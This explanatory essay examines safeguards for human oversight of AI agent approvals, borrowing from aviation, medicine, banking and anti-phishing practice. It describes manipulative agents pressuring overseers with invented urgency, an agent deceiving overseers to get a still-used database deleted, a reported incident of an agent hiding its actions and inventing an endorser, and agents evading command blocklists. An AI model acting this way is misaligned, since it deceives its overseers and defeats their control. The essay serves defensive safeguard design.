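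One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft alone. His colleague was resting, the phone lines were faulty, and a delayed flight to another airport kept drawing him to a second workstation. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' reconstruction, gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic |
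| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb as the pilot starts down | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain obeys |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

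All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no assigned duties had pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller, and kept descending. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed hundreds of feet beneath it.

The controller was honest and the danger was real, so a crew trained to detect lies would have found none. His instruction became deadly because TCAS issued the opposite order seven seconds later, and he never learned of that order. BFU finds in one passage that his words and tone conveyed considerable urgency, and in another that his phrasing was not urgent enough. Either way, the crew probably understood the instruction as a manoeuvre to avoid a collision. He also told them the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left, and the captain apparently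 searched the wrong side of the sky.

The captain had no clear rule for which order to follow. After the crash, the German broadcaster DW reported that European officials thought pilots already had to obey the onboard system, TCAS, while Russian officials expected their pilots to consider both orders and then decide. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, yet it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. BFU, which investigated the crash, counts such contradictions among its causes. BFU suggests that the captain may have trusted controllers, doubted that TCAS could override them, or not known that TCAS normally sends the other aircraft the opposite way. The investigators could not tell which applied, but a clear rule that he knew and accepted would have made all three irrelevant.

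In October 2002, BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, asked for a rule requiring pilots to obey TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even when a controller tells them otherwise. ICAO's revised procedure now requires this and forbids pilots to manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS order. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* contains the same duty in British law. Pilots may depart from the order if obeying it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over TCAS. The rule therefore allows exceptions, but most of them were chosen and ranked in advance.

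### What makes the warning worth obeying

This rule puts a machine's order above a person's, but it does not by itself justify doing whatever an AI system recommends, because TCAS has several properties that an AI agent asking for approval usually lacks. It answers one narrow question, and it has better information on that question than the controller. SKYbrary's *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* (2023), an aviation safety reference, explains that TCAS updates the aircraft's relative positions much faster than even the best radar does for controllers. The units in the two aircraft also coordinate, so that one orders a climb and the other a descent. And TCAS can issue only a short list of fixed orders, so it cannot add an emotional appeal, such as a warning that the captain's job is at risk.

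Engineers can also test a fixed rule in simulation. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) reports results from 500,000 simulated encounters based on US radar data. The chance of a near collision with TCAS was 1.59% of the chance without it when both crews obeyed, and 9.61% when one crew did not respond. The model produces about 3,000 near collisions per million encounters without TCAS, so there would be about 48 if both crews obey and 290 if one ignores its order. The Tupolev's crew did the opposite of what they were ordered to do, which goes further than ignoring the order.

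With both aircraft descending that night, TCAS could have reversed its orders and sent the Boeing up, but it didn't. Espindle and colleagues report that this failure to reverse is believed to have been a factor in the collision, and in a near collision over Japan the year before. The authorities gave TCAS priority before version 7.1 improved the reversal logic. This was reasonable, because an imperfect rule can still do better than a crew choosing between conflicting instructions in half a minute.

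In the "orders_copy" case, the closest counterpart to TCAS is software that reads the server's records. The agent is poorly suited to the same authority because it can choose its words freely, it may have mistaken the target, and nobody has tested it on half a million simulated deletions.

### Checklists for an operating-room crisis

A trial with surgical teams can show how much a rule helps on average, which one accident can't. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams from three US institutions through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. These crises are common in large hospitals but can be rare for any one clinician, just as a harmful request is rare for any one overseer. Each team handled a random half of its emergencies with a set of checklists and the other half from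 memory.

The teams missed 23% of the critical steps when working from memory and 6% when using the checklists. Adjusted for the hospital, the type of emergency, learning and fatigue, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one (95% interval 0.18 to 0.42). Every team did better with the checklists, and 97% of participants said they would want the checklists used if they were the patient.

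The trial measured steps rather than survival, and a checklist naturally raises a score that counts the kind of steps it lists. A later systematic review, *Cognitive aids in the management of clinical emergencies* (Greig and colleagues, 2023), also found that checklists and similar aids reduced missed steps in randomised trials, but it rated the certainty of that evidence as low, and most of the trials were simulations.

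A checklist only partly passes the test for a procedural safeguard. It works for a team that has forgotten a step, but somebody must first recognise the crisis and pick up the right card. An overseer who believes the "orders_copy" message may see no reason to look for a card. Software can remove this weakness by opening the checklist whenever an agent proposes a permanent deletion, regardless of the message.

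### Whether people follow the rule

One objection is that people skip rules under pressure, or follow them only in form. The TCAS rule is a good test of this because it is binding, pilots train for it, their own lives depend on it, and radar records what they do. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 orders from 12 months of flights in core European airspace.

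Crews were following the order correctly after eight seconds in 38% of cases by a strict standard. The figure was 55% by a standard that allows for reaction time and the aircraft's limits, and in another 31% of cases the aircraft was moving the right way but too weakly. Compliance with orders to climb or descend was much lower, at no more than 33% by either standard. The strict standard also classed 34% of all responses as opposite to the order, but Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that this is an overcount.

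Radar can't show why crews departed from the orders. They may have seen the other aircraft and trusted their eyes. EASA (2013), the European aviation regulator, warned that crews might read some manuals as permission to disregard an order on those grounds. ICAO cautions that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the order, and that visual impressions can mislead, particularly at night. An overseer who overrides a rule because the agent's explanation makes sense makes a similar mistake.

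People can also switch a safeguard off, sometimes by accident. In two weeks of data covering 122,068 flights, 696 had the collision-avoidance system TCAS in a mode that gives warnings but no instructions. Michalski and Drozdowski believe the crew had usually selected the wrong mode. The data listed TCAS as not operating on another 1,715 flights. Users of AI agents switch off safeguards deliberately when they tire of restrictions and choose a mode without enforced limits.

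Box-ticking is harder to detect. Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a checklist for every operation. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant change in deaths or complications across 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, after the province required such checklists, although the hospitals reported using them nearly every time. Staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's death rate was also low before the requirement, which left less room for improvement.

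This evidence is a serious problem for rules that people must carry out themselves. If a rule covers 80% of harmful requests but people follow it only 55% of the time, it stops 44% of them. Better drafting can increase coverage, but compliance in aviation has stayed low for years. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) still lists failure to follow TCAS orders among Europe's top five operational hazards.

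One remedy is to have the system carry out the rule. Airbus built an autopilot function that flies the TCAS manoeuvre while the crew monitor it, to avoid excessive or incorrect reactions (*Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation*, 2023). Crews can still take over, but Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that they left the autopilot on for 91% of TCAS orders in an analysis of more than 130,000 flights. These are the manufacturer's figures, and they measure whether crews accepted the automation, not whether each manoeuvre was correct. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, found in simulations that automatic responses significantly improved safety whatever rate of compliance it assumed, provided they began within four seconds.

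### A login key that a fake page can't use

Some systems enforce a rule so completely that the person's beliefs don't matter. The best example comes from phishing. The link in a phishing message often leads to a copy of a company's login page at a similar address, and the traditional advice is to inspect the address before typing a password. In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst asked 22 people to tell genuine websites from fakes. The best fake, a bank page whose address had two v's in place of a w, fooled more than 90% of them, even though they knew to look for fakes.

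A security key is a small device, or a chip in a phone or laptop, that proves who is logging in. It follows these steps:

1. When an employee registers the key with the genuine site, the key creates two linked numbers. It keeps one secret and gives the other to the site. It stores the secret number under the site's domain, the part of the address that identifies who runs the site.
2. At each login, the site sends a new random number for the key to sign.
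3. The browser passes this number to the key together with the domain that the page really came from. The employee doesn't type the domain, and the page can't falsify it.
4. The key looks up the secret number for that domain and uses it to produce a signature that covers both the random number and the domain. The site checks the signature with the number it received at registration.

On a fake page, the attack fails at the fourth step because the browser gives the key the fake domain, and the key has no secret number for it. The attacker could forward a random number from the genuine site, but any signature would name the wrong domain, and the genuine site would reject it. The login will fail even if the employee is convinced, frightened and pressing the key's button repeatedly. A six-digit code from a phone doesn't offer this protection, because a convinced employee will type it into the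 fake page and the attacker can use it on the real one within seconds.

Companies' experience fits this explanation. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had had a work account compromised by phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. In 2022, attackers sent at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare text messages that linked to a copy of its login page. Cloudflare said that three employees entered their passwords, but the attackers could not log in without the employees' keys. Because the three had not noticed the deception, the attack was a practical test of the procedural safeguard.

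Neither company had a control group, and both were describing their own defences. Even so, the mechanism explains the results, which look much better than what training achieved in the healthcare trial. An attacker can still persuade a help desk to reset an account, or steal a session after the employee has logged in. If a company keeps a weaker way to log in for people who have lost their keys, the rule does not cover it and attackers can use it too.

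### The same rules for AI agents

The equivalent rules for agents are partly in use, but researchers have tested very little of what they do for an overseer under pressure:

| Rule | What makes it hold | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Software fills in the request form from system records | Software writes the form, but the overseer must read it | Hossain and colleagues tested a similar screen, without deadlines or threats |
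| The form keeps the agent's own argument apart | Software | No reported trial |
| No answer counts as refusal | Software | In use, but no reported trial of its effect on overseers |
| No approval can unlock certain actions | Software, if the agent has no other route | In use, but no reported trial with overseers under pressure |
| Urgency leads to a stricter route | Software chooses the route, but people may have to complete it | No reported trial |

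A fixed request form takes its facts from the systems involved and leaves the agent nowhere to write them. Suppose the records for "orders_copy" contradict the agent's story:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Permanently delete a database | The pending command |
| Target | "orders_copy" on staging-2 | The database server |
| User's instruction | Free up space, but keep anything in use | The original task |
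| Last connection | Today at 13:52, by the billing program | The connection log |
| Other copies | None found | The backup catalogue |
| Agent's reasons | Closed until the overseer has gone through the other fields | The agent |

The company could add a rule that blocks the deletion of any database that a program has used in the past week, unless a second copy exists. When the rule blocked a deletion, the form would have no approve button. An overseer who believed everything they were told about the full disk still couldn't delete the database and would have to look for space elsewhere.

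The form should include the agent's reasons, because the agent may have found something that the records don't show, such as corrupted data. But these reasons should not fill any of the factual fields, and they should come last. The luggage-screening experiments also support this order.

Even with the screen that showed the most information in the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, because they could read the facts and still approve. A rule that ties the decision to the facts prevents this in the cases it covers. The form also depends on accurate records. The agent in AISI's July incident hid what it had done, so the software should take its facts from logs that the agent can't change.

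With refusal as the default, the request is denied if the eleven minutes run out without an answer. If silence counted as approval, an overseer who was still searching the log at 14:30 would lose the database. People who are frightened, confused or away from their desks often do nothing, so doing nothing should lead to the mistake that is easier to repair. OpenAI's Codex already refuses a request when its automated reviewer runs out of time. Anthropic's service leaves an unanswered request waiting, which protects the database equally well but also holds up the agent's other work.

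Refusing requests by default may cause harm when stopping is dangerous, such as when an agent controls a cooling system and asks to keep the pumps running. The rule's writers should therefore choose a safe state for each kind of action. For most deletions, payments and messages, the safe state is for the agent to do nothing.

No approver should be able to allow certain actions. An organisation might decide that no agent may delete the last copy of customer data. A list of forbidden commands enforces this poorly, because an agent can often get the same effect with a different command. It is safer to give the agent an account that has no permission to delete, so that even an approved command fails. A person who needs to delete the data can do it themselves through a separate account. Of these rules, this one is the most like the login key, because even the most persuasive message can't get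 an overseer to grant a permission they don't hold. Like the key, it fails if the agent can get around it, for example by finding an administrator's password in a file.

People tend to relax their checks when a message is urgent, so the system should require stricter checks, such as a second approver, for urgent requests to take irreversible actions. A manipulative agent would then gain nothing by inventing a deadline. The main argument against this rule is that it would also delay an honest agent facing a real emergency.

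The route's strictness should depend mainly on what the action would do, as recorded by the system, and not on whether the request sounds urgent. The manipulative agents that Sabour and colleagues tested rarely used urgency, and an agent could learn that leaving out a deadline leads to an easier route. A stated deadline could make the checks stricter but never looser. A friendly request to delete the only copy of a database would face the same checks as a frightening one.

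## Waiting periods, call-backs and second approvers

A stricter route for irreversible actions needs checks that still work when the overseer believes the message. Three candidates are much older than AI agents. A waiting period delays the action so that strong feelings can fade and missing facts can turn up. A call-back verifies the request through a channel the requester doesn't control, such as a phone number the company already had on file. A second approver brings in someone the requester may not have pressured. Banks, hospitals and US states have tried such checks on people who might act in haste, with very uneven results.

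### Holding a payment for three more days

Fraud victims who send the money themselves are in much the same position as overseers under pressure. They have the authority to approve the payment, and someone is often telling them to hurry. UK banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to another 72 hours, according to HM Treasury's *Payments* (2026). Guidance from the FCA, the financial regulator, gives the total as up to four business days.

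According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the bank can delay a payment only if it has reasonable grounds, by the end of the next business day, to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and needs more time for enquiries. It may hold the payment no longer than necessary. *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, a government announcement, adds that the bank has to tell the customer about the delay and explain how to unblock the payment. The bank also pays for any interest or late fees the delay costs the customer.

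A hold is better than a warning because it doesn't depend on the customer noticing anything wrong. It is still not a full procedural safeguard, because the bank has to identify which payments to hold, and a customer who still believes the fraudster may get the payment released. Much depends on the conversation with the customer during the hold. In Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which a UK regulator commissioned, bank staff described specialist teams talking to customers directly until they reconsidered, or "breaking the spell".

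HM Treasury told Parliament in June 2026 that it collects no data on how many frauds the UK hold has stopped. Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. But banks also became liable for reimbursing eligible victims that month, and they brought in new monitoring, warnings and specialist teams as well as holds, so the effect of the holds alone is unclear. One firm that added holds for riskier payments as part of a larger programme lost about half as much as it had forecast, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group.

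The banks' trade association, UK Finance, reports that the same kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. Both figures can be right, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, which may be long after the payment, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happened. To make its periods comparable, Frontier Economics also measured value only from scams that victims reported within six months, so its 21% figure leaves out scams that took longer to report.

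A short hold should work worst against slow scams. PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026) reports that 43% of victims pay within an hour, but that a substantial share of scams develop over weeks. A three-day hold gives a panicked victim time to calm down, but it is short for someone who has spent a month getting to know the fraudster and isn't panicking. The friendly manipulative agents in the study by Sabour and colleagues were more like a fraudster who builds a relationship than one who causes panic.

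Other countries are taking similar steps, with no better measurements of their effect. Russian banks can hold a payment for 48 hours, and since the start of 2026 they have screened payments against twelve warning signs instead of six, according to PASMI's *Антифрод банков в 2026 году*, an article on a Russian news site. They stopped about 16.8 million attempted thefts in the first quarter of 2026, while 495,800 succeeded, but those totals cover every kind of blocking, not just holds. In the United States, a bill introduced in June 2026 would allow extended holds on suspicious checks and wire transfers (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026)).

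Holds also delay legitimate payments. Banks did not give Frontier Economics comparable data on how many, though one bank pointed out that stopping a business payment can leave staff unpaid.

### Waiting to collect a handgun

Researchers have far more data on waiting periods for guns. Some US states make buyers wait, often for a few days, before collecting a gun. The main argument for these waits is that they could prevent suicides. *Prevalence of long gun use in Maryland firearm suicides* cites research in which 71% of suicide attempts came within an hour of the decision, and 24% within five minutes. A wait of several days would outlast many of these crises. It could also prevent deaths rather than only postpone them, because few people who survive an attempt die in a later one.

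Most estimates suggest that waiting periods for gun purchases reduce gun deaths, but the size of the effect varies a good deal. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used every change in state policy since 1970 and found that waiting periods cut gun homicides by roughly 17%. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises work by Arnold and Priestley (2025), who found about 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* gives a best estimate of only 2% fewer gun suicides, with a 95% interval from 9% fewer to 6% more.

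*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) gives the largest recent estimate for suicides. It uses county records from 1959 to 2019 and finds that gun suicides fell by 12% where states adopted a waiting period and rose by 4.5% where states repealed one. Longer waits had larger effects, as expected if the delay itself helps.

Some of their other results make the 12% hard to rely on. Suicides by other methods rose by 12.6% after repeal. A rule about buying guns should barely affect those, so something else was probably pushing suicides up in the repealing states. They also report that gun suicides fell by 14.4 per 100,000 among white people but by only 0.92 in the whole population. It is hard to see how both can be right when most of the population is white. In an earlier draft, Compta and Hadah (2025) put the overall fall at 0.5 per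 100,000, which was not statistically significant.

Comparing states before and after a change in the law is also risky. Wisconsin dropped its 48-hour wait in 2015, but *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (Powell, 2026) shows that the state's handgun suicide rate had already been climbing relative to states that kept their waiting periods. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rates the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as moderate, which seems fair.

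So forced delay probably prevents some impulsive deaths, though a reduction of a few percent in gun suicides is more plausible than 12%. The average effect can be small even if the effect on the people the rule reaches is large, because a waiting period does nothing for somebody who already has a gun at home. In the previous section's formula, *c* × *f*, the law covers a small share of cases (*c*) but may work well in those (*f*).

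Arnold and Priestley also found that the laws had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. A delay does less when there is a quick way around it, and this matters for AI agents too. An agent that has to wait for permission to delete a database may be able to empty its tables straight away.

### What a delay gives an overseer

The gun studies apply only partly to overseers, because an agent can remind an overseer every ten minutes that time is running out, while nobody does this to a gun buyer during the wait. A short pause may also not calm people much. In the experiments that Shields and colleagues pooled, stressed people showed no sign of recovering as more time passed before a memory test. A five-minute pause on an approval button is therefore better justified by the facts that can arrive in that time than by any calming effect.

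Some delays reveal facts that nobody would otherwise have. Before engineers delete a system they believe is unused, they sometimes run a "scream test", in which they disconnect it and wait to see who complains. For "orders_copy", the software could block every connection to the database for a day while keeping the data. If the billing program depends on it, billing will fail within hours, its owners will get in touch, and an engineer can restore the connection with one command. This works even if the overseer suspected nothing. However, it causes a short billing failure and frees no disk space.

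### Two calls from a fake boss

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer. It asked for a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues, but all of them were deepfakes, imitations made with AI. The employee then made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office, according to the Hong Kong police.

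That July, as Bloomberg reported, a Ferrari executive got WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition from an unfamiliar number. They appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive then got a phone call in a voice that imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent well. He noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

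The Arup employee and the Ferrari executive were both suspicious and looked for confirmation. The employee got it on a video call that the fraudsters had set up, so they controlled what the employee saw. The executive stayed on the fraudster's line but asked for something the fraudster didn't have. The Arup employee already suspected the first message, so training the employee to be more suspicious of it would have changed nothing.

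Under a call-back rule, anyone asked to make a large or unusual transfer hangs up, finds the supposed sender's number in the company's existing directory, and calls it. The Arup employee contacted head office only after sending the money, and calling before the first transfer would probably have saved it. The rule works better if it applies to every transfer above a set amount, because it then doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a voice sounds mechanical.

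Two cases can't show how often call-backs work, and companies have more reason to talk about a fraud they stopped than about one that succeeded. The case for call-backs rests mostly on logic, since a fraudster who controls only one channel can't answer on another.

When an AI agent makes a request, the overseer usually knows who sent it but should check what the agent reports about other people. If the agent says "the billing team no longer uses this database", the overseer should ring the billing team. In the July incident that AISI reported, an agent invented a second programmer to endorse its code. A maintainer who insisted on speaking to endorsers, using contact details from an independent source, would have found nobody to ring.

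### Nurses who check each other's work

Hospitals have decades of experience with second approvers. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. They distinguished two kinds of check. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose alone and then compares results. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "This is 5 ml, all right?"

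Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 3,296 of them, an independent check for 36, and an incomplete check or none for 231. For these doses, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check as without (95% interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the benefit may be small or nil. Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it, and the odds of an error in those doses were 0.71 times as high as in the rest. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have chosen to, or the nurses may have chosen to check at calmer moments, when errors were less likely anyway. The rule requiring two people produced almost no independent checks in practice, and with only 36 of them, the study can't show whether independent checking works.

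Reviews have found little evidence to settle whether a second checker reduces medication errors. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami and colleagues, 2012) found one randomised trial, in which a second nurse reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per thousand doses, or by about 29%. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) identified three good studies. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no difference, and the third reported only how often staff did the checks.

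A simulation provides better evidence that a second person can help. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted errors for emergency and intensive care nurses to find. 91% of nurses working alone missed a wrong dose, compared with 67% of pairs. 46% of nurses working alone missed a wrong vial, while no pairs did. Each group had only about 20 nurses or pairs, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that two people catch an obvious error far more reliably than a subtle one.

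Approval software often recreates the primed check by showing the second approver the agent's reasons, with a green tick and a colleague's name underneath. The tick suggests that someone has already looked at the request, so it is natural for an approver at the end of a long day to approve it too.

### How much a second reviewer can catch

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of harmful requests, and a harmful action goes ahead only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *m*². In general, the probability is

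*m*² + *r* *m*(1 − *m*),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. To see why, score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each reviewer's score has variance *m*(1 − *m*), so the covariance of the two scores is *r* times that. Both scores are 1 with probability *m*² plus the covariance.

| One reviewer misses | Both miss, independent (*r* = 0) | Both miss, *r* = 0.5 | Both miss, *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
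| 24.2% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 24.2% |
| 30% | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| 55% | 30.3% | 42.6% | 55% |
| 86.4% | 74.6% | 80.5% | 86.4% |

The first and third rows use the miss rates that Hossain and colleagues measured with their best screen and with a plain prompt. The last row uses the miss rate from a trial by Anthropic. Two reviewers with that miss rate would let through about 75% of harmful requests even if their misses were independent.

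Reviewers' misses are rarely independent, even when the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose half of all harmful requests are easy, and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard, and each misses 55%. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is then 30%. Even if the reviewers err independently within each half, 15.3% of harmful requests are missed by both, mostly hard ones, which corresponds to a correlation (*r*) of about 0.3. Anything else the reviewers share, such as an alarming message, a screen that leaves out the connection log or a night shift, will raise *r* further.

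The formula also assumes that *m* stays the same when reviewers know that somebody else is checking, and it may not. If each reviewer relaxes and misses 45% of harmful requests instead of 30%, with *r* still at 0.5, then 32.6% of harmful requests will get past both. The company would be slightly worse off than with one reviewer who felt responsible and missed 30%.

A second reviewer also refuses some harmless requests. At the rates Hossain and colleagues measured for the plain prompt, two independent reviewers who both had to approve a request would let through 30.3% of harmful requests and 84.1% of harmless ones. A single reviewer with the best screen did better on both, approving 24.2% and 85.8%. That reviewer took about as long as two people would with the plain prompt. A company with money for only one improvement should probably improve the screen before hiring a second reviewer.

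### The EU's rule on two people

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, already requires two reviewers in one narrow case. Its fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Nobody using such a system may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

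The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are some of the most likely uses of the technology.

Lawmakers were right to choose the word "separately", since a second check influenced by the first would hardly qualify. But both people start from the same match suggested by the software, and a wrong match may mislead them both, as wrong verdicts misled the face matchers tested by Hua and colleagues. The paragraph doesn't require them to compare the faces before seeing how confident the system is. The Act's introductory recitals also allow one of the two to be the person operating the system, who may be the least independent of it.

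Article 14(5) does not cover AI agents that need approval to delete databases or send payments. A company that wants two people to approve those actions has to design the arrangement itself.

### When the agent can write to everyone

Fraudsters normally control one or two communication channels, but an AI agent working inside a company may have accounts on the company's email, chat and ticket systems. It could then reach the overseer, the second approver and anyone they might call to check. In that case, each safeguard needs conditions that a bank or a hospital could mostly assume were met.

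During a waiting period, the software should save the agent's further messages about the request to a file instead of delivering them, so that the agent can't alarm the people who will decide again or lobby them. The hold has to cover any command from the agent that would have the same effect, which here is destroying the data in "orders_copy", or the agent will find a command that isn't covered. The wait should start when the software notifies the people who might be affected. Otherwise, an agent could file the request on a Friday evening and let the wait run out over the weekend.

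The contact details for a call-back have to come from a directory the agent can't edit. A phone number may not be enough if the agent can redirect calls or imitate a colleague's voice. Meeting in person is safer, and so is a confirmation the colleague signs with a hardware security key. The Ferrari question would be a weak defence here, because an agent that can read the executive's messages may know which book it was.

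The colleague may also have heard from the agent already. If asked "Is it all right to delete this?", they could simply repeat what the agent told them. If asked "Please open the connection log and tell me the last entry", they have to read the log, which in this case shows that the billing program connected at 13:52.

A second approver is useful only if the agent doesn't know in advance who it will be. The software can choose someone at random from a qualified pool after the agent has filed the request, and block the agent from contacting that person until they have decided. It should show the second approver the system records first and hide the first approver's decision. It should collect both decisions itself, because an agent that carries messages between approvers could tell each of them that the other has agreed.

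A company can test whether two approvers are independent by sending both the same planted harmful requests and counting how often both approve. Two independent approvers who each approve 30% of these requests would be expected to both approve 9%. If the true joint rate were 19.5%, the company would need about 70 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These safeguards rely on at least one record the agent can't change. If the agent can rewrite the connection log, it can mislead the overseer, the billing team and the second approver, and a longer wait only gives it more time to do so.

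## Moving routine approvals from people to automated checks

Waiting periods, call-backs and second approvers all take people's time, so a company can use them for only a small share of what its agents do. Supporters of automated checks think that most other requests should never reach a person, even if software judges no better than a careful reader. They argue that few people keep reading carefully when requests arrive by the dozen, and that each dull request makes people a little less likely to read the next one.

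### How people stop reading

People got used to ignoring security prompts long before AI agents existed. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to warnings after seeing them repeatedly, and studies of Android phones in which users paid little attention to permission requests and understood them poorly.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August figures put the rate at 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most requests are harmless. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which can't get bored, approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests.

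By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for permission, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

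*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

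If this is how people behave, the fair comparison for an automated check is a busy person who clicks through approval prompts or has already turned them off, rather than an ideal reviewer.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic made that comparison before making auto mode the default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and the dangerous command did not run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

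The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the rest of this table follows from the totals:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed (right-hand side of the table). Using them as second approvers would have lowered the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%, but it would have sent every routine request back to a person.

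Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's refusal rate stayed flat. The decline fits habituation, but fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the low average, since testers missed about 83% even near the start. They may have already formed the habit of approving prompts at work. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

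People did much better in two smaller studies. Volunteers using the plain prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of harmful requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. In both studies, participants had only to judge requests, and a large share of the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers were working on code, and each saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Most overseers encounter harmful requests in conditions closer to those, so 13.6% is probably the better guide to routine approvals, but it isn't a fixed limit on what people can do.

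### Why people still read plans

Claude Code users reject only 3% of single requests but 39% of plans. Part of this gap may arise because the button for rejecting a plan is labeled "No, keep planning", and the user can then tell the agent what to change. Some of these rejections are therefore requests for edits. Even so, the figures suggest that users haven't stopped paying attention altogether.

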